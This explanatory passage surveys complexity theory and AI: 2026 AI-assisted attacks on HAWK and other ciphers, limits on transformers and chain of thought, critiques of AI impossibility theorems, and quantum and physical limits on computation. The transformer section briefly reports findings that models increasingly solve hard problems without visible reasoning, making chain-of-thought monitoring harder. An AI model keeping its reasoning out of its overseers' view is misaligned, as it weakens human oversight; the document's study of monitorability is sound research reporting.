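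The numbers factored in these records are still much shorter than the 2,048-bit keys in common use. The number field sieve is the fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. The usual formula for its running time implies that each of the two 2026 records takes about 2.6 times as much computation as the one before, and that a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much as RSA-896. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and the estimate would not apply to a better method.

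### AI attacks on ciphers in 2026

The first notable AI attack of the year on a serious candidate for a standard was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme developed partly by Leiden University researchers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was competing in a selection process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on how hard it is to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice, a regular grid of points, correspond.

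Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains the attack. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the scheme faster to attack, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had an accessible one. Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The supervising researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with organisation. One of the model's agents gave up on the main idea too soon, but another pursued it and the two eventually agreed it worked.

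The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack takes three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remain impractical to attack because the work still grows exponentially. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but small keys were HAWK's main advantage. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

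Green points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack exploited a symmetry, much as Satsuma does in a SAT formula. This is worrying for public-key schemes, because they need structure to work and any of that structure might help an attacker.

Anthropic's results on symmetric ciphers were more modest. AES, the most widely used one, repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, 10 times with a 128-bit key. Claude made an attack on a weakened seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, which is far beyond anything practical. Against LEA, a cipher for small devices, Claude found an attack on 13 of its 24 rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed about 2^86 steps. The full versions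 of both ciphers remain unbroken.

In November Anthropic published four papers on the lattice problems behind several newer cryptographic standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, found that the papers contain no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The one new attack needs a quantum computer and more than 2^1000 operations, even against the weakest settings of those standards (Martin, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026).

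A more serious announcement followed on 2 December, when US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist both ordinary and quantum computers, and that they plan to move their own systems to such standards by mid-2027. After reviewing Anthropic's published research, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in those standards.

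### Do we get the benefits of P = NP without the costs?

In a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow argues that AI and other advances bring most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. He calls this present situation "Optiland". Solvers, protein prediction and AI-written proofs support the claim about good consequences, although none of these methods has the guarantee on every input that P = NP would give.

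The claim about codes still fits symmetric ciphers well, but for public-key cryptography it needs more qualification than it did in June. AI found something experts had missed in HAWK, a scheme that might have become a standard, and the December statements concern systems already in use. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. If AI eventually broke every public-key encryption scheme but no good symmetric cipher, we would have reason to think that we live in Minicrypt, where people could still encrypt their disks but would have to share keys in advance to communicate privately.

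The attacks so far could also lead to stronger cryptography. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing has this effect. HAWK, for example, was attacked before anyone had deployed it. A scheme that survives many such attacks deserves more confidence, but its survival doesn't prove a lower bound on the work an attacker needs.

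### Ciphers from unsolvable problems

One proposed response is to base cryptography on problems that no algorithm can solve for every input, however intelligent its designer. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) suggests several, including the halting problem and Hilbert's tenth problem, deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

As Zhang acknowledges, however, a cipher uses particular inputs of limited size. A user has to generate an equation together with a secret solution, and an attacker who knows the size limit can find a solution by trying all the possibilities. Security again depends on how long the search takes on typical inputs, which undecidability doesn't determine. If a program can check a guessed key in polynomial time, finding the key is an NP search problem. A fast algorithm for NP would therefore break the cipher, even if the general problem behind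 it is undecidable.

Zhang's own example shows that the proposal is far from a usable cipher. Alice and Bob share a random string s of n bits. Alice applies a fixed set of quadratic formulas to s and publishes the result, along with another random string r. To send one secret bit, she counts the positions where s and r both have a 1 and flips the bit if the count is odd. If s is 101 and r is 110, the count is 1, so she flips the bit. A theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin shows that an attacker who could predict whether the count is odd noticeably better than chance could also invert the quadratic formulas.

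The example's security therefore depends on the ordinary but unproved assumption that the formulas are one-way. Alice and Bob also have a simpler option. They already share the n random bits of s, so Alice can encrypt an n-bit message by flipping each bit where s has a 1. If they use s only once, the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original except its length, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power.

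## Do complexity theorems show what neural networks cannot do or learn?

Several theorems establish limits on neural networks, but these limits usually hold under narrower conditions than people claim. The best-known arguments concern the number of steps a language model can take before it answers, the computation behind each word, the difficulty of training, and a conflict between reliability and human-level ability.

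### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each list a weighted average of the others, and a small calculation then transforms each list separately. The network does this for all the tokens at once. After the last layer, it outputs one new token, adds it to the text and starts again.

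Each new token therefore comes from a computation that is very wide but only as deep as the number of layers. This is why theorists compare transformers with circuits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The relevant class, TC0, contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with the same number of layers however long the input is. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. Such circuits can add up a long list of numbers in a few layers, which is much of what attention requires.

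A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, if its numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal showed this in earlier work, and their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) examines what changes when the model can write such steps before answering.

TC0 probably excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as finding where the first of five cups ends up after many shuffles, following one-way links through a network, and evaluating an ordinary circuit. These limits depend on unproved conjectures that TC0 is smaller than certain classes containing it, such as P. Proving limits without such conjectures is difficult. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a lower bound for transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input would also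 be a lower bound for a type of shallow circuit, so proving one would be a technical breakthrough.

Experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) fit the theory. Small transformers had to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without intermediate steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Writing out the partial results makes the task easy, because each new token then requires only one more rearrangement.

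### What intermediate steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. To read the symbol at the head's present position, the transformer has to find the last time the head was there. Attention can average the past moves but not sum them, so a head at position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty. Normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length, removes this difference. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical and attention can match them.

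The number of intermediate tokens determines how much this helps:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need logarithmic memory |
| About n | Tasks such as tracking the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

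The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual normalisation. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* similarly proves that T tokens are enough to evaluate a circuit with T gates.

So the depth argument applies to the computation of a single token. A model that can write polynomially many tokens has only the limits that all polynomial-time programs share, including being unable to solve Succinct Circuit Value.

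Even for single tokens, the limit applies to inputs that grow while the number of layers stays fixed. We can combine a thousand shuffles in ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows that transformers can use this method if the number of layers grows with log n. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a maximum input length. Combining that many shuffles would take 18 rounds, which a network with 100 layers could complete if each round needs at most five layers.

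The exact bounds also vary with the details of the model. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a tighter bound for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. This bound is expressed in a logic that can count and add.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Neither finding contradicts the TC0 result, which does not quantify how much a particular network can do in one pass. A better-trained network may use its layers more efficiently or find parallel methods like the pairing of shuffles. The theorem does not imply that a model must write down its reasoning whenever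 a problem seems to need several steps.

### A budget for each token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base a broader claim on the amount of computation a transformer does per token. They estimate that a transformer performs about N² · d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the question is. For example, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input.

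Their theorem is that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n less than N, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate". In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². Their examples include multiplying matrices, finding shortest paths between all pairs of points, and listing every string of a given length.

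The time hierarchy theorem does not show that these tasks need n³ steps. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies matrices in fewer, and the algorithm that Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October 2026 finds shortest paths in slightly fewer. It is also a mistake to treat the matrix dimension n and the prompt length N as the same measure of size. A prompt with two 100 × 100 matrices contains at least 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million. The schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications, well within the computation available for a single token.

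A more basic problem is that the limit on computation applies to each token, and an answer can have many tokens. Listing all strings of 20 zeros and ones means writing about a million strings, but each token takes very little computation because each string is the previous one plus one in binary.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each token still takes the same amount of computation, but the simulation result above shows that many small steps can add up to a large computation. The second, that models are allowed too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, is sound, but allowing more tokens relaxes this limit on total computation.

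Tools relax the limit further. Sikka and Sikka mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. A model with access to a computer can write a program of a few lines that prints them all. The theorem explicitly covers agents, but its proof counts only the operations inside the language model. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or a model combined with more rigorous software, can do more.

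They also argue that agents cannot check each other's work, because confirming that a 20-city tour is the shortest means comparing it with about 10^17 others. Only exhaustive checking requires those comparisons. Linear programming methods proved an 85,900-city tour optimal without listing the alternatives.

When a diagonal argument does apply, it shows that a system must make mistakes, but not how often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point about similar proofs based on the halting problem. The errors these proofs guarantee could all fall on inputs that almost never occur.

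### Training and cryptography

A network may be able to represent a function that no practical training method can find. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training even a tiny network is NP-complete (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026). The network has two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Given a list of examples labelled 0 or 1, the problem is to decide whether any weights classify all of them correctly.

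Linear programming can find the weights for a single unit in polynomial time. A second hidden unit makes this harder. Suppose the output is 1 only when both hidden units output 1. Every example labelled 1 must then make both units output 1, but an example labelled 0 needs only one of them to output 0, and the training method must select which one. With fifty examples labelled 0, there are 2^50 combinations of these choices.

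This is a worst-case result, and Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar caution that it does not make every practical case hard. The result also depends on the network being so small. With about as many hidden units as examples, it is easy to find weights that fit any consistent set of labels. Developers can choose a larger network, so the theorem is not much of an obstacle to them.

Cryptography gives a stronger limit because it applies to any kind of network or program the learner uses. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that some simple functions are hard to learn if systems such as RSA are secure. Take the RSA key from before, with N = 55 and e = 3. Anyone can encrypt 2, 3 and 4 to get 8, 27 and 9, label each result by whether the original number was even or odd, and make as many training examples as they like this way. A learner that could predict the labels of new encrypted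 numbers would extract information about secret messages without the private key.

For realistic keys, this should be infeasible, even though someone with the secret key can compute the labels quickly. Kearns and Valiant concluded that if these ciphers are secure, no polynomial-time method can learn every function in TC0 from examples, even slightly better than chance. TC0 contains the functions computed by small circuits of majority gates with a fixed number of layers. If RSA were broken, pseudorandom functions built from any other one-way function would still give a similar result for small circuits in general.

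### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that human-like behaviour is infeasible to learn. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program of at most K bits that behaves like a person.

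Dr. Ingenia has to meet a very low standard. If people might respond to a situation in 5 out of 1,000 possible ways, a random response is human-like 0.5% of the time. Her program only has to beat chance by a margin that shrinks no faster than polynomially as the situation grows, and her method can fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they call the theorem that it is intractable the Ingenia theorem.

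The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get samples, each a string labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to tell which case holds. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this, assuming that randomised polynomial-time programs cannot solve all NP problems.

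1. Suppose a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K = k.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. For instance, 100,000 samples are enough to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50%.
4. Repeat this many times, since M may fail on some runs, and keep the best program.
5. If it clearly beats chance, the first case holds. Otherwise the second almost certainly does.

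M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", and that better performance on tests cannot change this.

The second step is the weak point. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, while the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a polynomial-time program can generate. A method that learns how people behave need not work on those samples. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, but this was already well known.

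Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with image recognition in the proof. The rest of the proof would stay the same, so it would also show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although computers have done this well since 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof covers only distributions that a polynomial-time program can generate. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is too weak, because it still allows strings of symbols that no person would produce. The restriction also allows labels from a cryptographic hash function, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar.

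A defender could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, with pen and paper. But then the training data might include the intermediate steps, which would make the algorithm much easier to learn, or it might include the program itself. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for learners whose design suits their data, as convolutional networks suit images. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

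Guerzhoy's criticism seems decisive, and the theorem has another problem. Language models already choose plausible next words far more often than chance, which is enough to meet the low standard at the lengths tested so far. The theorem describes what happens as situations grow without limit, so it gives no size at which this success should end.

### Accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once:

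- It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- It is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every instance that a human can provably solve.

The proof adapts Turing's argument about the halting problem. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always halt. We write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "halts", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A can't answer "halts", because G would then run forever. So G stops. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot give the correct answer.

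In this simple version, if A always finishes, we could also run G and watch it stop. The full proof uses a program that must halt on infinitely many inputs, so running it is not enough. People can prove that if A is accurate, the program always halts. Trusting A lets them assume that it is accurate and conclude that the program does always halt. Their "provable" solution therefore depends on an assumption that the definition does not require them to prove or even to have good evidence for.

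A may be able to follow the same proof, but it cannot state the conclusion without making it false. The people can state it because the program does not use their answer. A second AI system that trusted A could solve the problem just as well, so the theorem does not show a difference between humans and machines.

A version with a time limit is closer to complexity theory. For any limit T, some program provably does not halt within T steps, but an accurate A must answer "don't know" about it unless A runs for nearly T steps. With T = 2^100, A could not finish in practice, while people who trust A's accuracy can give a short proof that the program does not halt in that time. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into the question of whether a route exists in a huge network described by a small program. They also extend the argument to checking programs for harmful behaviour, and to systems that give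 roughly correct probabilities instead of certain answers.

Retraining A to recognise G does not remove the limit, because we can write a new program that calls the retrained system. But Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is worst-case, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. In most uses, a system would be little less useful if it answered "don't know" about programs designed to contradict it.

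### Would the same arguments apply to the brain?

The depth argument applies to the brain's quick judgements. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so a decision made in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. Given more time, the brain can keep computing without producing any output, because its activity feeds back into itself. A standard transformer has to write tokens to continue beyond its last layer. The two therefore differ in design, though not in what they can eventually compute.

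The budget argument applies equally to people. A brain does a limited amount of work per second, and nobody can list a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi in a minute. Both people and language models can manage larger tasks by taking longer, writing things down and using computers.

People also cannot learn to decrypt RSA from examples, so the cryptographic limits on learning give the brain no advantage over neural networks. The Ingenia theorem is different. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that human thinking may itself be tractable, but they claim that finding a program for it is not. Yet evolution and childhood learning did produce human minds. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy argues that if producing such minds is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. A simpler explanation is that worst-case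 hardness does not apply to the problem evolution solved.

The trust argument also applies to people, with one change to the program. Suppose G takes as input Alice's answer to whether G halts, runs for ever if she says "yes", and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes false statements, she cannot say "yes", but an AI system that trusts her can prove that G stops.

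## Could quantum computers or other physics lift the limits?

As far as anyone knows, ordinary computers, neural networks and brains can all simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a problem outside P is hard for all of them. Quantum computers seem to differ, because they can factor numbers in polynomial time and no published method does this on an ordinary computer. But they probably can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and machines that could do so would need physics that nobody has observed.

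### Why a quantum computer doesn't try every answer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers called amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, so describing 300 qubits takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. The computer can also evaluate a formula on a superposition (combination) of all 2^n assignments, but measuring the qubits yields only one string. Popular accounts are therefore misleading when they conclude, as they often do, that it tries every solution in parallel. The probability of measuring each string is the square of the size of its amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal, the result is a random assignment, the same as from flipping coins.

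Useful quantum algorithms rely on interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so different routes to the same result can cancel. If one route leads to a wrong answer with amplitude 1/2 and another leads to it with amplitude −1/2, that answer never appears, although either route alone would produce it a quarter of the time. It is hard to arrange such cancellations without knowing which answers are wrong.

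BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer can make the error probability as small as desired. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1990s that BQP lies within PSPACE. The amplitude of a result is a sum over all the computational paths that lead to it. There can be exponentially many paths, but a program can add their contributions one at a time, reusing the same memory.

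Given enough time, an ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can, and neither can solve the halting problem. Because PSPACE contains BQP, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for Succinct Circuit Value would put all of EXP inside PSPACE, which few theorists expect. For the same reason, a proof that BQP is larger than P would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

### Factoring

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors numbers by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 55, the RSA number used earlier, we can divide the powers of 12 by 55 and keep the remainders. These are 12, 34, 23 and 1, after which they repeat. The square of 34 leaves remainder 1, so 34² − 1, which is 33 × 35, must be a multiple of 55. Euclid's method then shows that 33 shares the factor 11 with 55, and 35 shares the factor 5. If a starting number doesn't work, we try another.

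For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is usually far too long to list before it repeats. A quantum computer can compute the powers in superposition and then use interference to cancel nearly all the results that carry no information about the period. This takes polynomial time and would break RSA on a large enough machine. But factoring is probably not NP-complete, so Shor's algorithm is little evidence that quantum computers could solve 3-SAT quickly.

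### Searching without clues

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm works for any problem in which a program can test whether a string is a solution. Suppose one of four strings is the solution. Each starts with amplitude 1/2, and one test of the superposition changes the solution's amplitude to −1/2. The average amplitude is now 1/4. The next operation reflects every amplitude about this average, which turns 1/2 into 0 and −1/2 into 1. Measuring the qubits is then certain to give the solution after one test, while an ordinary program may need three.

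With a million strings, each amplitude starts at 1/1,000. The first round raises the solution's amplitude to about 3/1,000 and the second to about 5/1,000. After about 785 rounds, it is close to 1. An ordinary program needs about half a million tests on average. In general, Grover's algorithm reduces 2^n tests to roughly 2^(n/2).

In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidates needs at least on the order of √N tests to reliably find a solution among N candidates. If an algorithm makes T tests when no candidate is a solution, each test spreads a total probability of 1 over the candidates, so some candidate receives at most T/N over the whole run. If that candidate were the solution instead, each test would change the machine's state in proportion to the candidate's amplitude, and these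 changes would add up to at most 2T/√N. The algorithm can therefore detect the solution reliably only if T is at least on the order of √N. With a trillion candidates and 1,000 tests, the total change is at most 0.002, which is too small.

Aaronson's 2005 survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* explains that this proof depends on the linearity of quantum mechanics. Until someone measures the qubits, each part of a superposition evolves independently of the others, so the part that contains the solution cannot affect the rest.

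Bennett and colleagues stress that their bound does not rule out a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. Such an algorithm would have to exploit the structure of the formula, as the best ordinary algorithms do. Plain Grover search takes about 1.41^n steps for 3-SAT with n variables, slower than the 1.33^n steps of an ordinary algorithm that uses the clauses.

The quantum adiabatic algorithm, which Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed around 2000, does use the clauses. It starts with a physical system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes the system until its lowest-energy state encodes a solution. If the change is slow enough, the system ends in that state. Early simulations with up to 20 variables suggested polynomial running times. But Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Vazirani constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version needs exponential time, because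 nearly all assignments lead towards one that satisfies most of the clauses but not all.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Shor's algorithm needs an input with a rare repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that without some structure like this, quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions. Their conjecture is about the number of queries, meaning how many times an algorithm reads its input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the input to a row of closed boxes that each hold a 0 or a 1. An ordinary query opens one box, while a quantum query can act on a superposition of boxes.

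*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) confirmed the conjecture. A research system running a non-public Anthropic model at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) produced the proof, which also has a Lean version. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a different proof.

If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The theorem is that every such polynomial has at least one influential bit, unless its value hardly varies. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

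0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Here x₄ has by far the most influence. If it is 0, the value lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and if it is 1, the value lies between 0.6 and 0.9. An ordinary program can read x₄, substitute the result, look for the most influential remaining bit, and repeat until the value is nearly constant.

Turturean's bound is (4T)^8 ε^−14 δ^−8 ordinary queries for an error of at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. This is polynomial, but it comes to about 10^35 when T = 10 and ε and δ are both 0.1, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to simulate a quantum computer.

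The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture rules out exponential savings in queries for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that most researchers already doubted that such savings existed, and rejects a claim on social media that the proof ended the dream of quantum supremacy. The proof does not affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of quantum physics and chemistry. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, point out that the analogous statement is false for search problems, which ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries even on random inputs.

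Real planning and inference problems are far from random, so the theorem leaves open whether quantum computers could exploit their structure.

### How many operations fit in the universe?

Physics also limits how many steps any computer can take. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* starts from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one joule, this is about 6 × 10^33 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors slows each one down and leaves the total rate the same.

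Lloyd then multiplies the energy density of the universe by the volume that light could have crossed since the Big Bang, which gives roughly 10^68 joules. Ignoring small factors, that much energy allows 10^102 operations a second. The universe is a few times 10^17 seconds old, so it can have performed about 10^120 operations. By Lloyd's generous estimate, all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed 10^31 operations.

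Since 10^120 is about 2^399, a blind search over 400 bits would use up all these operations even if each candidate took only one. Grover's algorithm would raise the limit to roughly 800 bits, but that figure is too high because the algorithm's rounds must run one after another. Fitting 10^120 rounds into the age of the universe would allow less than 10^−101 seconds for each, and most physicists doubt that times shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, have any physical meaning. Dividing the search among M quantum computers makes it only √M times faster. If no round can be shorter than the Planck time, the limit falls to about 600 bits, even with the search divided in this way.

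Lloyd's estimate covers only the past. By the same formula, a universe ten times as old could have performed a hundred times as many operations, which would let an ordinary blind search handle fewer than seven additional bits.

A better algorithm can matter much more. At 1.33^n steps, 10^120 operations are enough to solve any 3-SAT formula with about 970 variables, and SAT solvers handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables. The Stockmeyer–Meyer bound of 10^125 gates is different because it applies to every possible circuit for its problem.

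### Soap bubbles, analog machines and time travel

Some proposals use physical processes to search for solutions. The Steiner tree problem is to connect a set of points with lines of the shortest total length, where the lines may meet at extra junctions. The problem is NP-hard, but according to computer science folklore, a soap film between two glass plates quickly settles into the shortest network for any arrangement of pegs. In 2004, Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor used this claim to argue that P = NP.

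Aaronson tested the idea with glass plates, copper rods and soapy water, mostly using three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest tree, but not always, and with more pegs the results were worse. The same pegs could produce different trees each time, and some trees didn't connect all the pegs. Ordinary physics predicts this, because a film can settle into a shape that no small change improves, just as a rock can stay in a mountain crevice although there is lower ground beyond the ridge.

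Analog machines are more powerful in theory. Arnold Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine could solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time if it could add, subtract, multiply, divide and round down real numbers of unlimited precision in one step each. The machine does this by packing exponentially many digits into a single number. Starting with 2 and squaring 230 times produces a number with about 1.7 × 10^69 binary digits. The holographic bound, a limit from black-hole physics, allows at most about 1.4 × 10^69 bits for each square metre of a region's surface, so a machine the size of a desktop computer could not store many more digits than that.

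A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. General relativity has solutions with such paths, but nobody knows whether they exist. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) proves that access to these curves would let both classical and quantum computers efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The proof uses David Deutsch's rule that whatever enters the loop must have the same probabilities as whatever comes out. For example, if someone would go back and kill their grandfather whenever they are born, the rule is satisfied when they are born with probability 1/2 and the grandfather is killed with probability 1/2.

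To solve 3-SAT, we send a candidate assignment, written as a number, round the loop. A program leaves the number unchanged if it satisfies the formula and otherwise adds 1, returning to zero after the last candidate. If the formula has a solution, the only consistent histories are those in which the number is already a solution when it arrives, so we get a solution even though the program tests only one candidate.

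The method for PSPACE sends the complete memory of a computation around the loop, along with one extra bit. Each pass carries out one step. When the computation ends, the program sets the extra bit to the answer and restarts the computation. In a consistent history, the memory can be at any stage of the computation, but the extra bit must always hold the correct answer. Conversely, an ordinary program with polynomial memory can find a consistent history by starting with any string and applying the loop's program repeatedly until the sequence of strings must have entered a cycle.

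The same limit holds for quantum computers with access to such a loop. So even time travel under Deutsch's rule wouldn't make Succinct Circuit Value easy, unless PSPACE = EXP.

### Could hardness be a law of physics?

Aaronson suggests using the infeasibility of NP-complete problems as a guide to physical law, much as physicists use the impossibility of perpetual motion. This principle would count against closed timelike curves, numbers of unlimited precision, and small nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that some such corrections would let an error-free quantum computer solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time by separating two nearly identical states.

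Aaronson's example of the principle is that no physical procedure can decide in general, with probability at least 2/3 and within 10^80 seconds, whether a network of 10^8 points contains a clique of 10^7 points.

One objection to this principle is that a mathematician could refute it without an experiment, by finding a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems. Aaronson therefore proposes separating the mathematical assumption that no such algorithm exists from the physical assumption that no device can speed up blind search exponentially. The physical assumption seems the better guide, because the search bound is a theorem for quantum mechanics as we know it. The mathematical assumption is still a conjecture, and several conjectures about hardness failed in 2026.

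It is also unclear why NP-complete problems should have this special status. In 1990 a physicist could have assumed that factoring was infeasible and wrongly concluded that quantum computers were impossible. Aaronson replies that fast factoring is far less radical than fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, but admits that this is an intuition.

### Would quantum hardware set off superintelligence?

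Some writers on AI expect quantum computers to help cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpass people. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace the link between quantum computing and superintelligence to Nick Bostrom in 1998. They argue that quantum computers cannot solve uncomputable problems, that exponential speedups are known only for particular tasks, and that there is no evidence that general intelligence depends on quantum effects.

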